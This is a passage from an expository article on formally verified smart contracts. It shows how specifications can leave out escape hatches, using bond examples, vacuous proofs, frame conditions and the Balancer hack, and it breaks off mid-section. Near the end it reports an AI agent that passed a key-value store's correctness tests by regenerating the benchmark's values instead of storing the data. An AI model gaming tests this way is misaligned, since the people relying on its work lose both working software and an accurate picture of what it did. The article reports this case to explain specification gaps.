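# Verified code whose formal specification omits an escape hatch

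## What does a proof about code establish?

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and several distributed systems this way, and more recently smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money. The proof shows only that the program meets its specification. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a program can pass verification and still not behave as its author intended if the specification permits more than the author meant to permit.

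The limit matters most when one party verifies code to reassure another. For example, the owner of the code might promise in ordinary words that they cannot take back a deposit before a certain day, and attach a proof. If the specification omits an event that lets the owner take it back earlier, the proof can be correct even though the promise is false. An event after which the code no longer does what its owner promised is called an *escape hatch* or *release condition*.

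### The vocabulary

A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that none can rewrite it alone. Ethereum's developer guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, describes it as code (a set of functions) and data (its state) at a fixed address. It can hold a balance, it runs as programmed, and anyone can call its functions by sending a transaction, whose effects nobody can undo. The guide repeats the computer scientist Nick Szabo's comparison to a vending machine, which gives out a snack for the right money with no shopkeeper present. The guide's sample contract is a cupcake vending machine with an owner, and only the owner may call the function that refills it. That privilege is harmless here, but functions reserved for one caller are common in smart contracts, and the example below depends on one.

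*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification as a formal description of the properties the system must have, together with the assumptions made about its surroundings, such as the network. The specification of a single function usually consists of a *precondition*, which the prover assumes before the function runs, and a *postcondition*, which it proves to hold afterwards. A token transfer might have the precondition that the sender holds at least the amount sent, and the postcondition that the sender's balance has fallen by that amount and the recipient's has risen by it. An *invariant* is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, for instance that all the balances of a token add up to its total supply.

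A finite proof can show by induction that an invariant holds after every sequence of calls to a contract, however long. Certora's *Invariants*, from the manual of a widely used prover for smart contracts, describes the two steps. The prover first checks that the invariant holds once the contract has been set up. It then takes an arbitrary state in which the invariant holds, runs each function of the contract from there with arbitrary arguments, and checks that the invariant still holds.

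Checking a contract against its specification is largely automatic. Certora says its prover compiles the contract and the specification's rules into one logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables can make such a formula true. In effect, the solver looks for a state, caller and argument for which the property fails. If there are none, the property is proved. Otherwise, the solver returns a *counterexample*, a concrete case that the programmer can replay. Sometimes the solver runs out of time before reaching an answer. According to *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, the manual for the checker built into Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, the tool then warns that the failure "might happen here".

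### Why an agent would offer a proof

An agent (a person, a firm, or a piece of software acting for one) often does better if it can make commitments it cannot break. A supplier, for example, will ship early if the buyer cannot withdraw the payment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the shared systems that AI agents would need, identifies the inability to commit credibly as a key reason rational actors miss cooperative outcomes. It expects smart contracts and similar software to be the more fruitful remedy in the short term. One agent writes the terms of a transfer into a contract on a blockchain, where the other agent can inspect it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds that such contracts could work without a central authority to enforce them.

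In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out that instructions and agreements are only text and cannot make a software agent comply, and that a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care about a breach. Their system requires the agent to supply a machine-checkable proof before each action runs. The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997. A program arrives with a proof of its safety, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so the recipient need not trust whoever found it. AI systems have also made proofs easier to find.

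*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. In this version, the players submit programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, DupocBot (from "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program. This works because the theorem DupocBot tries to prove is what its player cares about. With a contract, somebody has to choose which theorem to prove, and it may well be the party the contract is supposed to constrain.

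The *committer* is the party that claims to have bound itself, and the *counterparty* is the party that relies on the claim. The counterparty could read the code, but wants a proof mostly to save effort. Fonseca and colleagues note that a specification is often smaller and simpler than the program, so people can review it by hand. The counterparty reads the specification and leaves the program to the machine, so it doesn't see anything in the program that the specification omits.

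### A bond that does not bind

Suppose an agent locks 100 tokens in a smart contract as a bond and promises that it cannot take them back before day 30. The contract has two functions:

```
withdraw()
    if today is before day 30, fail
    send all the tokens to the agent

migrate(destination)
    if the caller is not the agent, fail
    send all the tokens to destination
```

The specification has one property, with the precondition that the day is earlier than 30 and the postcondition that a call to "withdraw" fails and moves nothing. The solver proves it almost instantly. The function's first line lets a call continue only if the day is not earlier than 30, which contradicts the precondition. The proof is therefore correct for any caller, whatever else the contract's state contains.

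On day 5 the agent calls "migrate" with a second account of its own as the destination, and gets its 100 tokens back. Calls to "withdraw" still fail until day 30, as the specification requires, but the agent's promise was false when the agent made it.

A developer may have an innocent reason to include a function like "migrate". Code on Ethereum typically can't be changed once it is deployed, so someone who fears finding a fault later might build in a way to move the funds to a repaired version. The counterparty can't tell from the proof whether that was the motive, and the motive doesn't affect the bond's safety.

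The same pattern appears in RareSkills' *Certora Prover*, a tutorial for smart-contract developers. It lists six sensible properties for a financial contract, including that balances always add up to the total supply and that no balance can rise without a deposit. It then describes a version in which the programmer forgot to restrict the function that destroys tokens, so any stranger can wipe out anyone's holdings. All six properties still hold, because destroying tokens lowers a balance and the total supply together, and no property on the list forbids a balance from falling.

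The obvious way to repair the bond's specification is to write a rule that covers every function instead of naming particular ones. Certora's *Parametric rules* explains how to write a rule about an arbitrary function *f*, which the prover then checks against every function in the contract. For the bond, the rule would be that calling any *f* before day 30 leaves the contract with at least as many tokens as it had before the call. Under this rule, the prover rejects the unchanged code and returns a counterexample in which *f* is "migrate", the day is 5, and the balance goes from 100 to 0. Choosing which property to check is hard to automate. Bernardi, Dor and colleagues (2020), in *WIP*, a report on checking contracts with Certora's prover, say that stating the properties was the hardest part of the work, harder than proving them.

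### Code, specification and promise as sets

The point becomes exact with a little set notation. Call a complete record of one possible history of the contract (who called what, when, and what happened) a *trace*. Let C be the set of traces the code can produce, S the set the specification allows, and P the set the promise allows. By the standard definition, as *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) gives it, a system satisfies a property exactly when all of its traces lie in the property's set. So the proof establishes

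C ⊆ S,

while the promise is kept only if

C ⊆ P.

The *specification gap* is S \ P, the set of traces that the specification allows but the promise forbids. The trace "lock on day 0, migrate on day 5" is in C and S but not in P.

If the gap is empty, S lies inside P, so a proof that the code meets the specification also proves that it keeps the promise. If the gap is not empty, the specification allows an escape hatch, but the code may not contain one. For example, deleting "migrate" from the bond without changing the specification leaves S and the gap unchanged. The same proof still works, but the agent now cannot get its tokens before day 30. A counterparty that sees only the specification and a certificate of the proof cannot tell whether the bond contains "migrate".

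Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use the same kind of picture for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and stress that the verifier checks only that the program's behaviours lie inside the specification's. In the extreme case, the postcondition is "true" and every program passes. A precondition that can never be satisfied has the same effect, because the postcondition then never has to hold. A proof that succeeds for such a reason is *vacuous*. Milder cases are harder to spot. Huang and colleagues take a function that should return the largest number in a list, with the postcondition that the result is at least as large as every element. This specification allows the answer 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

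Silva and colleagues call a specification *weak* if two programs both verify against it but give different outputs for the same valid input. One of their cases is a function that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. Their tool replaced the function's entire body with an instruction to return 0, and the result still verified. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a longest allowed step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

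By that standard the bond's specification is weak, but a weak specification is not the same as a specification gap. Huang and colleagues say explicitly that their measure compares the specification with the program and does not try to infer what anyone intended. Suppose the agent adds a second property to the bond's specification, accurately stating that "migrate" lets the agent send all the tokens anywhere on any day. The specification and code now match perfectly, but the promise is as false as before. The counterparty is better off in one respect, since the hatch now appears in the document it reads. Conversely, a specification that leaves open which message the contract logs after a payment is weak in a way that need not worry anyone.

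So the specification has to be compared with the promise, which exists in ordinary words. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, observes that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. Expert reviewers are not a full substitute. In Lahiri's example, experts gave a strong rating to a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, although an empty list always satisfies it. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) recalls a similar distinction from older work on software requirements, between a specification, which concerns behaviour at the boundary between machine and world, and a requirement, which concerns the intended effect in the world. Ciliberto and colleagues write the requirement formally as well and prove that the specification implies it, a condition they call *adequacy*. They concede that such a proof leaves open whether the formal requirement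 expresses what the parties meant.

### What a proof catches that a test misses

Proofs are still far stronger evidence than tests, so they narrow down where an escape hatch can be.

A test runs the code on particular inputs, and fuzzing runs it on thousands or millions of random ones. Suppose the agent had hidden its exit inside "withdraw" itself, so that the function pays out early if the caller supplies one secret number. A number on Ethereum can take 2^256 values, roughly 10^77, so a million random tests would hit the secret one with a probability of about 10^-71. A prover instead treats the caller's number as an unknown and has the solver look for any value that lets the call succeed. The Ethereum guide *Formal verification of smart contracts* gives a simple example, a function that fails only for inputs above 5 and below 10. Given those two inequalities, the solver returns a value such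 as 7. In the rigged bond, it would return the secret number, however obscure the agent had made it.

Bernardi and colleagues checked whether the token supply stays bounded in an early test release of an auction contract from MakerDAO, which runs a digital currency on Ethereum. The prover found a starting state from which calling the function that closes an auction pushes the supply to the top of the number range. To exploit this, an attacker would open an auction, bid for an extremely large prize, wait an hour with no rival bid, and close the auction. Human auditors and bounty hunters found the same bug independently, but random testing can easily miss it because triggering it takes several calls in the right order with extreme values.

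RareSkills notes that no tool can recover the input of a cryptographic hash from its output. An agent could try to exploit this limit by making "withdraw" pay out early to anyone who supplies the input behind a published hash. The solver could not find that input, but this would not prove that "withdraw" never pays out early. A sound prover, one that never passes a false property, would leave that property unproved, and the agent would have no certificate to show.

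So if code still has an escape hatch after a sound proof, either the specification omits the hatch (as it omits "migrate"), the hatch violates one of the specification's assumptions (say, that no administrator ever changes the release day), or the hatch is in code that the proof did not cover, such as the separate contract that records who owns the tokens.

### Two failures of a different kind

A bug in a prover can make it report C ⊆ S when that is false. Fonseca and colleagues found two faults in one verification framework that let incorrect programs pass. Certora documents an example in its own tool, using a contract that stores a list of numbers and an invariant that every number in the list is 0. Anyone can break the invariant by adding a 2, but the prover still passes it. The new entry does not exist before the addition, so the attempt to read it fails, and the prover discards that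 case instead of reporting it. A corrected prover would catch this error with the same specification. No improvement to the prover would catch "migrate", because the code containing it does satisfy its specification.

Verified code can also receive false input. A smart contract cannot access data outside the blockchain directly, so it relies on services called *oracles* to supply it. Suppose the bond unlocks when an oracle reports that the agent has finished some piece of work, and the report is mistaken. The contract pays out as specified, and the proof still holds. The failure is in the link between the record and the fact, which Ciliberto and colleagues call *fidelity* and distinguish from adequacy. Either can fail without the other. The original bond, for example, has accurate records but omits the constraint that mattered.

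The distinction is less clear when the committer can influence the data. If the agent can decide what the oracle reports, then "unlocks when the oracle reports completion" effectively means "unlocks when the agent chooses", and the specification's assumption that the oracle is truthful becomes the escape hatch.

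## Where can a specification leave out a release condition?

The bond's specification left out the exit in "migrate" because its only property covered "withdraw". A specification can miss an exit in at least seven other ways, and most of them remain possible even when it covers every function.

In the formulas below, B is the number of tokens in the contract before a call and B′ the number after it, while *f* stands for any function, which anyone may call with any arguments. The repaired property then reads

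```
for every f:   day < 30  ⇒  B′ ≥ B
```

and will be called the *no-exit rule*. After the first case the contract loses "migrate" and gets a different exit each time.

### Some functions are outside the property

```
as written:    day < 30  ⇒  withdraw() fails
as promised:   for every f:   day < 30  ⇒  B′ ≥ B
```

The prover's report on the first version has a single line, something like "withdraw blocked before day 30: verified". It looks complete because "withdraw" is the ordinary word for taking money out, and few readers would think to look for another way to take it out.

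A rule that seems to cover every function may still skip some. In Certora's language, an invariant can include a filter, which in the bond would change "for every f" to "for every f except migrate". Filters exist for performance reasons, and Certora's manual calls them unsound, but they also have harmless uses. In *When Invariants Aren't*, Barry and Kirstein checked the accounting of the digital currency DAI with a filter that skips one function because that function always fails. Filters are visible in the specification, but the prover also has command-line options that restrict the check to chosen functions or contracts. A counterparty that receives only the specification file cannot see those options.

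The exit may be in a different contract. Certora describes a tracker contract whose invariant is that its recorded supply equals a token's real supply. The prover checks only the tracker's own functions, so it passes the invariant even though a function of the token might change the supply without updating the tracker. The bond has the same weakness because its 100 tokens are recorded in the token's own contract. If the token's issuer can reassign them there, the bond can lose them even though the no-exit rule holds for every function of the bond.

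### A precondition excludes the case that matters

Suppose the agent can pause the bond contract, and "withdraw" pays out early during a pause so the agent can rescue the tokens if someone finds a fault.

```
as written:    for every f:   day < 30 and not paused  ⇒  B′ ≥ B
as promised:   for every f:   day < 30  ⇒  B′ ≥ B
```

The prover passes the first version of the specification for every function, including "pause", which moves no tokens. The report has a green line for each function, and the "not paused" condition looks routine because nobody expects a paused contract to behave normally. On day 5 the agent pauses the contract and withdraws.

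Authors often have good reasons for such conditions. A prover starts from arbitrary states, some of which the contract can never reach, so without extra assumptions it may return counterexamples that could never happen. Certora lets authors add these assumptions in *preserved blocks*, using the keyword "require". One example in the manual excludes calls from address zero. Certora's training slides describe these blocks as an "escape hatch" for telling the prover things one knows, and warn that they are dangerous.

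Let P(n) mean that the invariant holds after any *n* calls. An added assumption Q weakens the inductive step from "P(n) implies P(n+1)" to "P(n) and Q together imply P(n+1)", so the induction fails unless Q is always true. Certora's *Preserved blocks* contrasts "require" with "requireInvariant", which is sound if the author also proves the assumed invariant. For the bond, the author would have to prove that the contract is never paused, and that proof would fail at "pause".

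Preconditions on a function's callers raise a related problem. Dafny checks a precondition everywhere verified code calls the function, so the function can safely rely on it. On a public blockchain, however, the callers are strangers with unverified code. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, cannot check preconditions on such calls, so the developer must ensure they are met, according to Verus' *Calling verified code from unverified code*. The Verus guide suggests a wrapper that checks the condition at runtime before calling the function. Cok and Leino, in *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code*, propose a new kind of precondition for this boundary that creates proof obligations for both the caller and the function. A counterparty can more simply check whether the contract itself rejects calls that break the precondition.

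Sometimes the exclusion is accidental. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits a set of reference specifications in Lean, a proof assistant. Of the 80 flawed ones, 48 had encoding errors. The most common, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was meant. For example, a bond specification might sensibly assume that *if* the caller is the emergency guardian, the contract is paused. Written with "and", the specification covers only calls that the guardian makes during a pause and excludes all other callers, including the agent.

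### The postcondition omits what must stay the same

Suppose the contract stores the release day in a variable. A function "setPayout" lets the agent choose which account will eventually receive the tokens, and one extra line in the function sets the release day to today.

```
as written:    setPayout(a):   payout′ = a
               withdraw():     day < releaseDay  ⇒  fails

as promised:   setPayout(a):   payout′ = a  and  releaseDay′ = releaseDay  and  B′ = B
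               withdraw():     day < releaseDay  ⇒  fails
```

Each function has a true postcondition, but a postcondition allows any variable it omits to end up with any value. Readers will miss this because, in ordinary usage, "the payout account becomes a" implies that nothing else changes. A *frame condition* lists the memory a function may change and requires the rest to stay the same.

The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, shows the problem with two counters. The function "increment1" has the postcondition that counter 1 goes up by one. When a test sets both counters to 0 and calls the function, OpenJML can prove that counter 1 is 1 but not that counter 2 is still 0. Adding "counter 2 is unchanged" to the postcondition would work here, but nobody can list every unchanged variable in a large program, partly because a function can't see all of them. The practical solution is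 a clause that names counter 1 as the only thing the function may assign.

The prover must allow for the worst case when a specification doesn't list a variable, but a human reader tends to assume that nothing bad was left out. If the counterparty were a verified program whose proof depended on the release day, that proof would fail and expose the omission, whereas a person reading the specification gets no such warning.

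If the clause is missing, OpenJML lets the function change everything, whereas Dafny lets it change nothing that existed before the call. Dafny would therefore reject "setPayout" until the author listed the variables it writes. But the author could satisfy Dafny with "modifies this", a legitimate and common form that permits changes to every field of the object, including the release day. To make the clause precise, the author has to add that the other fields are unchanged or name the single field that the function may write.

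A specification may list exactly which locations a function can write and still be too weak. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026) give an example in C in *AutoFraming*, where they also note that work on machine-written specifications has largely neglected frame conditions. The function adds the first two numbers of an array and stores the sum wherever the caller directs. Its specification names the one location that the function may write, and the proof is complete. But if the caller directs the sum into the array's second element, the numbers 3 and 5 give 6 instead of 8, because the function overwrites the 5 before reading it. The specification also had to require that the output location not overlap the array.

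### Each step is constrained, but a sequence of steps is not

Suppose the agent's promise allows 1 token in total for running costs, and a function "payCosts" sends 1 token to an account that the agent names.

```
as written:    for every f:      day < 30  ⇒  B′ ≥ B − 1
as promised:   in every state:   day < 30  ⇒  B ≥ 99
```

The report shows that no single call to any function removes more than the allowance, whoever makes it. On day 5 the agent calls "payCosts" 100 times.

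The no-exit rule is also a rule about single calls, but it has no such hole. If B′ ≥ B holds for each call, the balance never falls below its starting value, however many calls are made. If each call guarantees only B′ ≥ B − 1, a balance that starts at 100 could fall to 100 − *n* after *n* calls, so by *n* = 100 the rule protects none of it. A rule about single calls extends to sequences if the relation it imposes is transitive, which a reader can check by working out what two calls in a row could do.

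An invariant avoids the problem because it constrains states. The prover would start "payCosts" from a state with 99 tokens, reach one with 98 and return that as a counterexample. Since it can start from any state that satisfies the invariant, it can find faults that need several calls to set up. Barry and Kirstein describe one in DAI's accounting that appears only if one function runs after another.

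A sequence of steps can also occur within a single call. Suppose a function "lend" sends all 100 tokens to a borrower's contract, lets that contract run, and fails unless the tokens are back at the end. An ordinary, or *weak*, invariant in Certora's language only has to hold when no function of the contract is running. The invariant B ≥ 99 therefore passes, although the agent's own contract can borrow the tokens and use them before returning them, for instance to cast any votes they carry. A *strong* invariant must also hold whenever the contract passes control to code that the prover cannot identify, so "lend" would violate a strong version of B ≥ 99.

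### The property forbids bad events but never requires the good one

A bond is of little use to a counterparty that can never collect it, so suppose the agent lets it claim the tokens until day 30 if the agent has not delivered the agreed work by day 20. The no-exit rule then needs an exception for the function "claim", and "claim" needs a property of its own.

```
as written:    claim() pays out  ⇒  caller = counterparty  and  not delivered
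                                    and  20 ≤ day < 30

as promised:   caller = counterparty  and  not delivered
               and  20 ≤ day < 30     ⇒  claim() pays out 100 tokens
```

The two versions have the same conditions and differ only in the direction of the implication. A version of "claim" that always fails satisfies the first property, and so does one that fails whenever the agent has set a certain switch. The agent can then deliver nothing, block the counterparty's claims, and withdraw on day 30. The counterparty wanted to see the report's statement that "only the counterparty can claim, and only after a missed delivery", and it is easy to misread "only if" as "if".

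Computer scientists call a property of the first kind a *safety* property. It requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up in a finite history. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite history can refute it, because the good event might still come later. The agent's promise has a deadline, so strictly speaking a breach would be visible on day 30. But a smart contract does nothing until somebody calls it, so the most it can guarantee is that a claim will succeed if the counterparty makes one. It can't guarantee that the network will process the claim in time, so that has to be assumed.

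Ordinary verified programs have the same gap. By default, Dafny requires a proof that a method finishes. An author can skip that proof by writing "decreases *", which makes sense for a server meant to run forever. The verifier then guarantees the postcondition only if the method returns, so a method that loops forever never has to meet it.

### The proof is vacuous, or assumes its conclusion

The impossible precondition that makes a proof vacuous is rarely obvious. Suppose the bond's specification uses an auxiliary function for the release day that returns 0 as a placeholder.

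```
as written:    releaseDay() = 0
               for every f:   day < releaseDay()  ⇒  B′ ≥ B

as promised:   for every f:   day < 30  ⇒  B′ ≥ B
```

The release day is 0 and day numbers start at 0, so no day comes before the release day and the no-exit rule holds for any code. The prover's report shows the rule as passed for every function. Certora's *Vacuity* warns that, by default, the prover marks such rules as verified although they are meaningless.

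CertiK, a firm that audits smart contracts, had a very similar problem with the Move Prover, a verifier for contracts in the language Move. Its auditors wanted to prove that a coin's set-up function leaves the owner with the right to mint more coins, and the proof succeeded. It still succeeded after they replaced the line that stores this right with one that destroys it. The prover even accepted the postcondition "false". The cause was in the library of the Aptos blockchain, where the specification of a function that looks up a coin's home address always gave address 0. This was a placeholder, because the prover could not express the true answer at the time. Since the set-up code requires the address to be 0x1234, the specification implied that the set-up function always fails, which makes any statement about what holds after a successful run true. Aptos has since corrected the specification.

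Two reasonable steps in a rule can also contradict each other. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives a rule that deposits money, transfers it and checks the recipient's balance, using the same transaction details for both calls. The deposit requires a payment and the transfer rejects one, so no case reaches the check. According to Certora's *Built-in Rules*, a function that fails on every input, usually because of a mistake in the prover's settings, makes every rule that calls it vacuous.

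A property can also be empty because its conclusion is always true. "The bond's balance never falls below zero" holds whatever the code does, because the contract stores balances as numbers that cannot be negative. Detecting empty properties is only a minimum standard. Certora's *Checking Specifications* calls the vacuity check useful but not a good measure of how much a specification covers.

A circular proof is harder to recognise because its conclusion is substantive. Suppose every function of the bond moves tokens through a helper called "custody", whose code the author leaves unverified.

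```
assumed:       custody():     day < 30  ⇒  B′ ≥ B
proved:        for every f:   day < 30  ⇒  B′ ≥ B

as promised:   the second line, proved from the code of custody()
```

A specification can leave out a release condition in an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof, and a rule with no exit can then follow almost directly from that assumption. When a method has no body, Dafny assumes its postconditions are true. In Verus, the marker "external_body" makes the tool use a function's preconditions and postconditions but ignore its code. Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* explains that projects often verify their core algorithms and leave things like input and output unverified, because verifying all the world's software is infeasible. The marker shows the *verification boundary*, the line between code covered by machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without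 them. Verus also has a declaration that attaches an assumed specification to a function from another package, and this declaration may be in a different file from the function. A counterparty that reads only the main theorem will not see it.

### A defined word means less than the reader supposes

Put "migrate" back into the contract, and let the specification contain a definition.

```
as written:    locked  means  status = "LOCKED"
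               for every f:   day < 30 and locked  ⇒  locked′

as promised:   locked  means  B ≥ 100
               for every f:   day < 30 and locked  ⇒  locked′
```

The rule is identical in both versions. In the first, "migrate" sends the tokens away but doesn't change the status field, so the contract still counts as "locked" even though it is empty. The report shows "tokens stay locked until day 30: verified". This is probably the most convincing of the omissions, because the property's name can repeat the promise exactly, and a reader who checks the rule but skips the definitions will find nothing wrong.

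Many specifications need definitions because they describe quantities that the code never stores. DAI's central equation, for example, uses running totals for the currency in circulation and for the debt behind it. Barry and Kirstein point out that a full proof would also have to show that each running total equals the sum it stands for. In the Aptos case, the stand-in was named "spec_coin_address" but returned a constant. The specification of that function was also marked "opaque", which tells the Move Prover to use the specification in place of the code, so the function's correct code did not affect the proof.

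Everyday words can also make a specification incomplete. In CertiK's example of sorting a list, an output can be "sorted" even if it has lost some elements and repeats others, so the specification must add that the output is a reordering of the input.

### The specification assumes an honest administrator

Suppose an arbiter can release the bond early, and the agent promises that this will happen only with the counterparty's consent.

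```
as written:    assume:        the arbiter calls release() only if the counterparty has consented
               for every f:   day < 30  ⇒  B′ ≥ B  or  the counterparty has consented

as promised:   for every f:   day < 30  ⇒  B′ ≥ B  or  the counterparty has consented
```

If "release" checks a recorded consent, the second version passes. If it checks only that the caller is the arbiter, the proof depends on the assumption that the arbiter is trusted. The bond is then only as reliable as the arbiter, which may be a second account belonging to the agent. The trust assumption looks routine in a list, and the result looks the same with or without it.

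An honest author has reasons to write such a line, because some decisions need human judgement and a contract that nobody can stop is also dangerous. Barry and Kirstein considered the fault in DAI's accounting harmless because only the currency's governance and trusted contracts can call the two functions involved. They add that governance could already do worse, and that its actions take effect after a delay in which users can leave. Their argument depends on who the administrators are and what users can do about them, which the proof doesn't cover.

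### Why the match with the promise cannot itself be proved

A better prover could deal with some of these omissions automatically, for instance by refusing filters or rejecting vacuous rules. However, Silva and colleagues note that a solver may miss a contradiction, so a rule that passes a vacuity check may still be vacuous. No prover, however strong its solver, could certify that a specification matches a promise made in words.

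Suppose two agents deploy identical copies of the original bond, including "migrate", with identical specifications about "withdraw". One agent promises that it cannot take the tokens back before day 30. The other promises only that calls to "withdraw" will fail before day 30. The specification matches the second promise exactly but omits most of the first. A checker that receives only the code, the specification and the proof, and not the promise, must return the same verdict for both agents, so it will be wrong about one of them.

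One can also write that sentence as a formula and prove that the specification implies it, as Ciliberto and colleagues do. This is worth doing because the formula may be a single line that both parties can read, but somebody still has to decide whether the formula matches the sentence, which is the original question again. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful specification as one that accepts exactly the input-output pairs that the informal description accepts. Nobody has the full set of pairs that the description accepts, so the paper's evaluation relies on finite sets of examples and is therefore an approximation.

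Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that nothing, not even a machine-checked proof, can in general certify that a written specification captures everything people want. In one of their cases, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns what clients have put in. It made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. No one had written down that the store must keep the data it was given. People often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state the rule behind their judgement, and sometimes they learn what they want only when they see a case. For example, a company may realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent processes its first large one. Nor can anyone list all the cases in advance. A model trained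 to predict people's judgements would not solve the problem, since it could agree with every past judgement and still be wrong about a new case. Krentsel and colleagues trace the idea to older work, including the economics of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract can provide for every contingency.

That claim is about open and changing systems, and a bond with one number and one date is much simpler. The counterparty can also prove a mismatch, though not a match, by finding one history that the specification allows but the counterparty would call a breach, such as "lock on day 0, migrate on day 5". A careful search that finds no such history is good evidence that the bond binds, but that evidence depends on somebody having understood the promise.

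Even a proof of the no-exit rule for every function, with no assumptions, doesn't settle what counts as taking back the deposit. Suppose that on day 5 the agent borrows 100 tokens from a third party and pledges its right to the bond as security. The locked tokens never move, so the rule holds. Whether the agent has "taken back" its deposit depends on what the original two parties meant by those words, which they may never have discussed.

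## Which verified smart contracts failed, and what had been proved?

On 3 November 2025 attackers drained pools of Balancer, an exchange that runs as smart contracts on Ethereum and other blockchains. Balancer's own post-mortem put the theft at $121.1 million, as AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports. Certora had used its prover in 2022 to prove two properties of these pools, and both still held during the attack.

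### Balancer's rounding error

A Balancer pool holds two or more kinds of token and swaps one for another. It uses its balances to compute D, roughly the total value it holds. When a customer takes out one kind of token, the pool charges enough of another to keep D from falling. Depositors receive shares in the pool, and BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) gives the price of a share as approximately D divided by the number of shares.

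Some pools hold tokens of slightly different worth. For example, one unit of an interest-earning token might be worth 1.058 units of ordinary ether. The pool therefore multiplies each amount by a rate to convert it into a common measure. Ethereum contracts calculate in whole numbers, so the pool has to round the result, and the usual rule is to round in the pool's favour. Balancer's conversion function always rounded down. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that this was wrong when a customer names the amount to take out, because the pool works with too small a request and so charges too little.

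The mistake is always less than one unit. A whole token is usually 10^18 units, so nobody would notice the mistake in a full pool. But Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, found that the attackers requested 17 units from a pool that held 18, at a rate of about 1.058. A simplified pool with those numbers shows how much the mistake can matter.

Suppose the pool holds 19 units of token A and 18 units of token B, and each unit of B is worth 1.058 units of A. The pool charges no fees and uses a simple pricing formula that keeps the product of the two balances constant. (Balancer's stable pools use a flatter formula, but it also makes the last few units of a token very expensive.) The pool converts its 18 units of B to 19.04 units of A, rounds that to 19 and gets a product of 19 × 19 = 361.

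A customer now asks for 17 units of B. They are worth 17.99, but the pool rounds this down to 17 and calculates that its holding of B will fall from 19 to 2. To keep the product at 361, it must hold 180.5 units of A, so it charges 162, rounded up. Only about 1 unit of B is actually left, so the product is about 181, roughly half what it was. If the pool had rounded 17.99 up to 18, it would have calculated that 1 unit would be left and charged 342.

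The next table adds the return trade, in which the customer sells the same 17 units back. The last row repeats the faulty calculation for a pool with 18,000 units of B and an equal value of A.

| Units of B in the pool | Pool treats 17.99 as | Customer pays | Customer gets back | Result for customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17 | 162 | 170 | gains 8 |
| 18 | 18 | 342 | 340 | loses 2 |
| 18,000 | 17 | 18 | 17 | loses 1 |

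The rounding mistake also occurs in the larger pool, but there the pool gains more from rounding the charge up than it loses to the mistake. A tester who tried realistic balances would therefore have seen the pool gain every time.

The attackers first had to nearly empty the pool. Balancer lets a customer run many swaps in one batch and settle only the net result, and these pools also let customers swap the pool's own shares as a token. Brener and colleagues describe how the attackers "borrowed" shares inside a batch and swapped them for the pool's tokens until fewer than about 100,000 units remained. The attackers then repeated three swaps. The first brought the balance to the edge of a rounding boundary, the second took out the badly rounded amount, and the third restored the balance so the cycle could start again. BlockSec reconstructed an attack with 25 such cycles on a pool where the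 crucial amount was 8 units. Those units were worth 8.918, but the pool counted them as 8, an error of about 10 percent in each cycle.

The attackers made their profit on the shares. In a pool with 1,000 shares and 1,000 tokens, each share is worth one token. An attacker borrows 990 shares and swaps them for 990 tokens. By the pool's accounting, 10 shares are now outside it, backed by 10 tokens. Cheap swaps then bring those 10 tokens down to 5, and the price of a share falls to half a token. The attacker buys 990 shares for 495 tokens, repays the loan and keeps 500 tokens. The original depositors still own 1,000 shares, but these are now worth 500 tokens.

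### Why both proofs were silent

Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) says the work ran from June to September of that year and covered three files of code, including the one for the pools that the attackers later hit. The prover found some bugs, and two Certora researchers also reviewed the code by hand. Certora concluded that the code was correct "with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora had written. Its 2025 analysis states the two main rules in words. With T for the total number of shares in existence and V for the pool's assets, they come to roughly this:

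```
proved:   the shares of all users together  ≤  T
proved:   for every f:   T′ > T   ⇒   V′ > V
```

The first rule does not mention the pool's assets. It holds in the example above because the depositors have 1,000 shares both before and after the attack. The second rule applies only when a function creates new shares. The attackers' swaps used existing shares, so the condition "T′ > T" was false and the rule held automatically. Read literally, the two rules would also allow a function that sent all of the pool's tokens to a stranger.

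The rules did prevent the pool from issuing shares for nothing. Many thefts have worked that way, and a pool that allowed it would be worthless. But neither rule guarantees that a share keeps its value, which is what depositors want to know.

As a second cause, Certora mentions that it had replaced the functions that calculate D with simplified versions to make the proofs manageable. It says such versions can hide small rounding errors that build up. But the specification would have missed the theft even with exact arithmetic, because a wrong charge would not have violated any of its rules.

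### Would the two later properties have caught it?

After the attack, Certora named two properties that it says would have caught the flaw.

```
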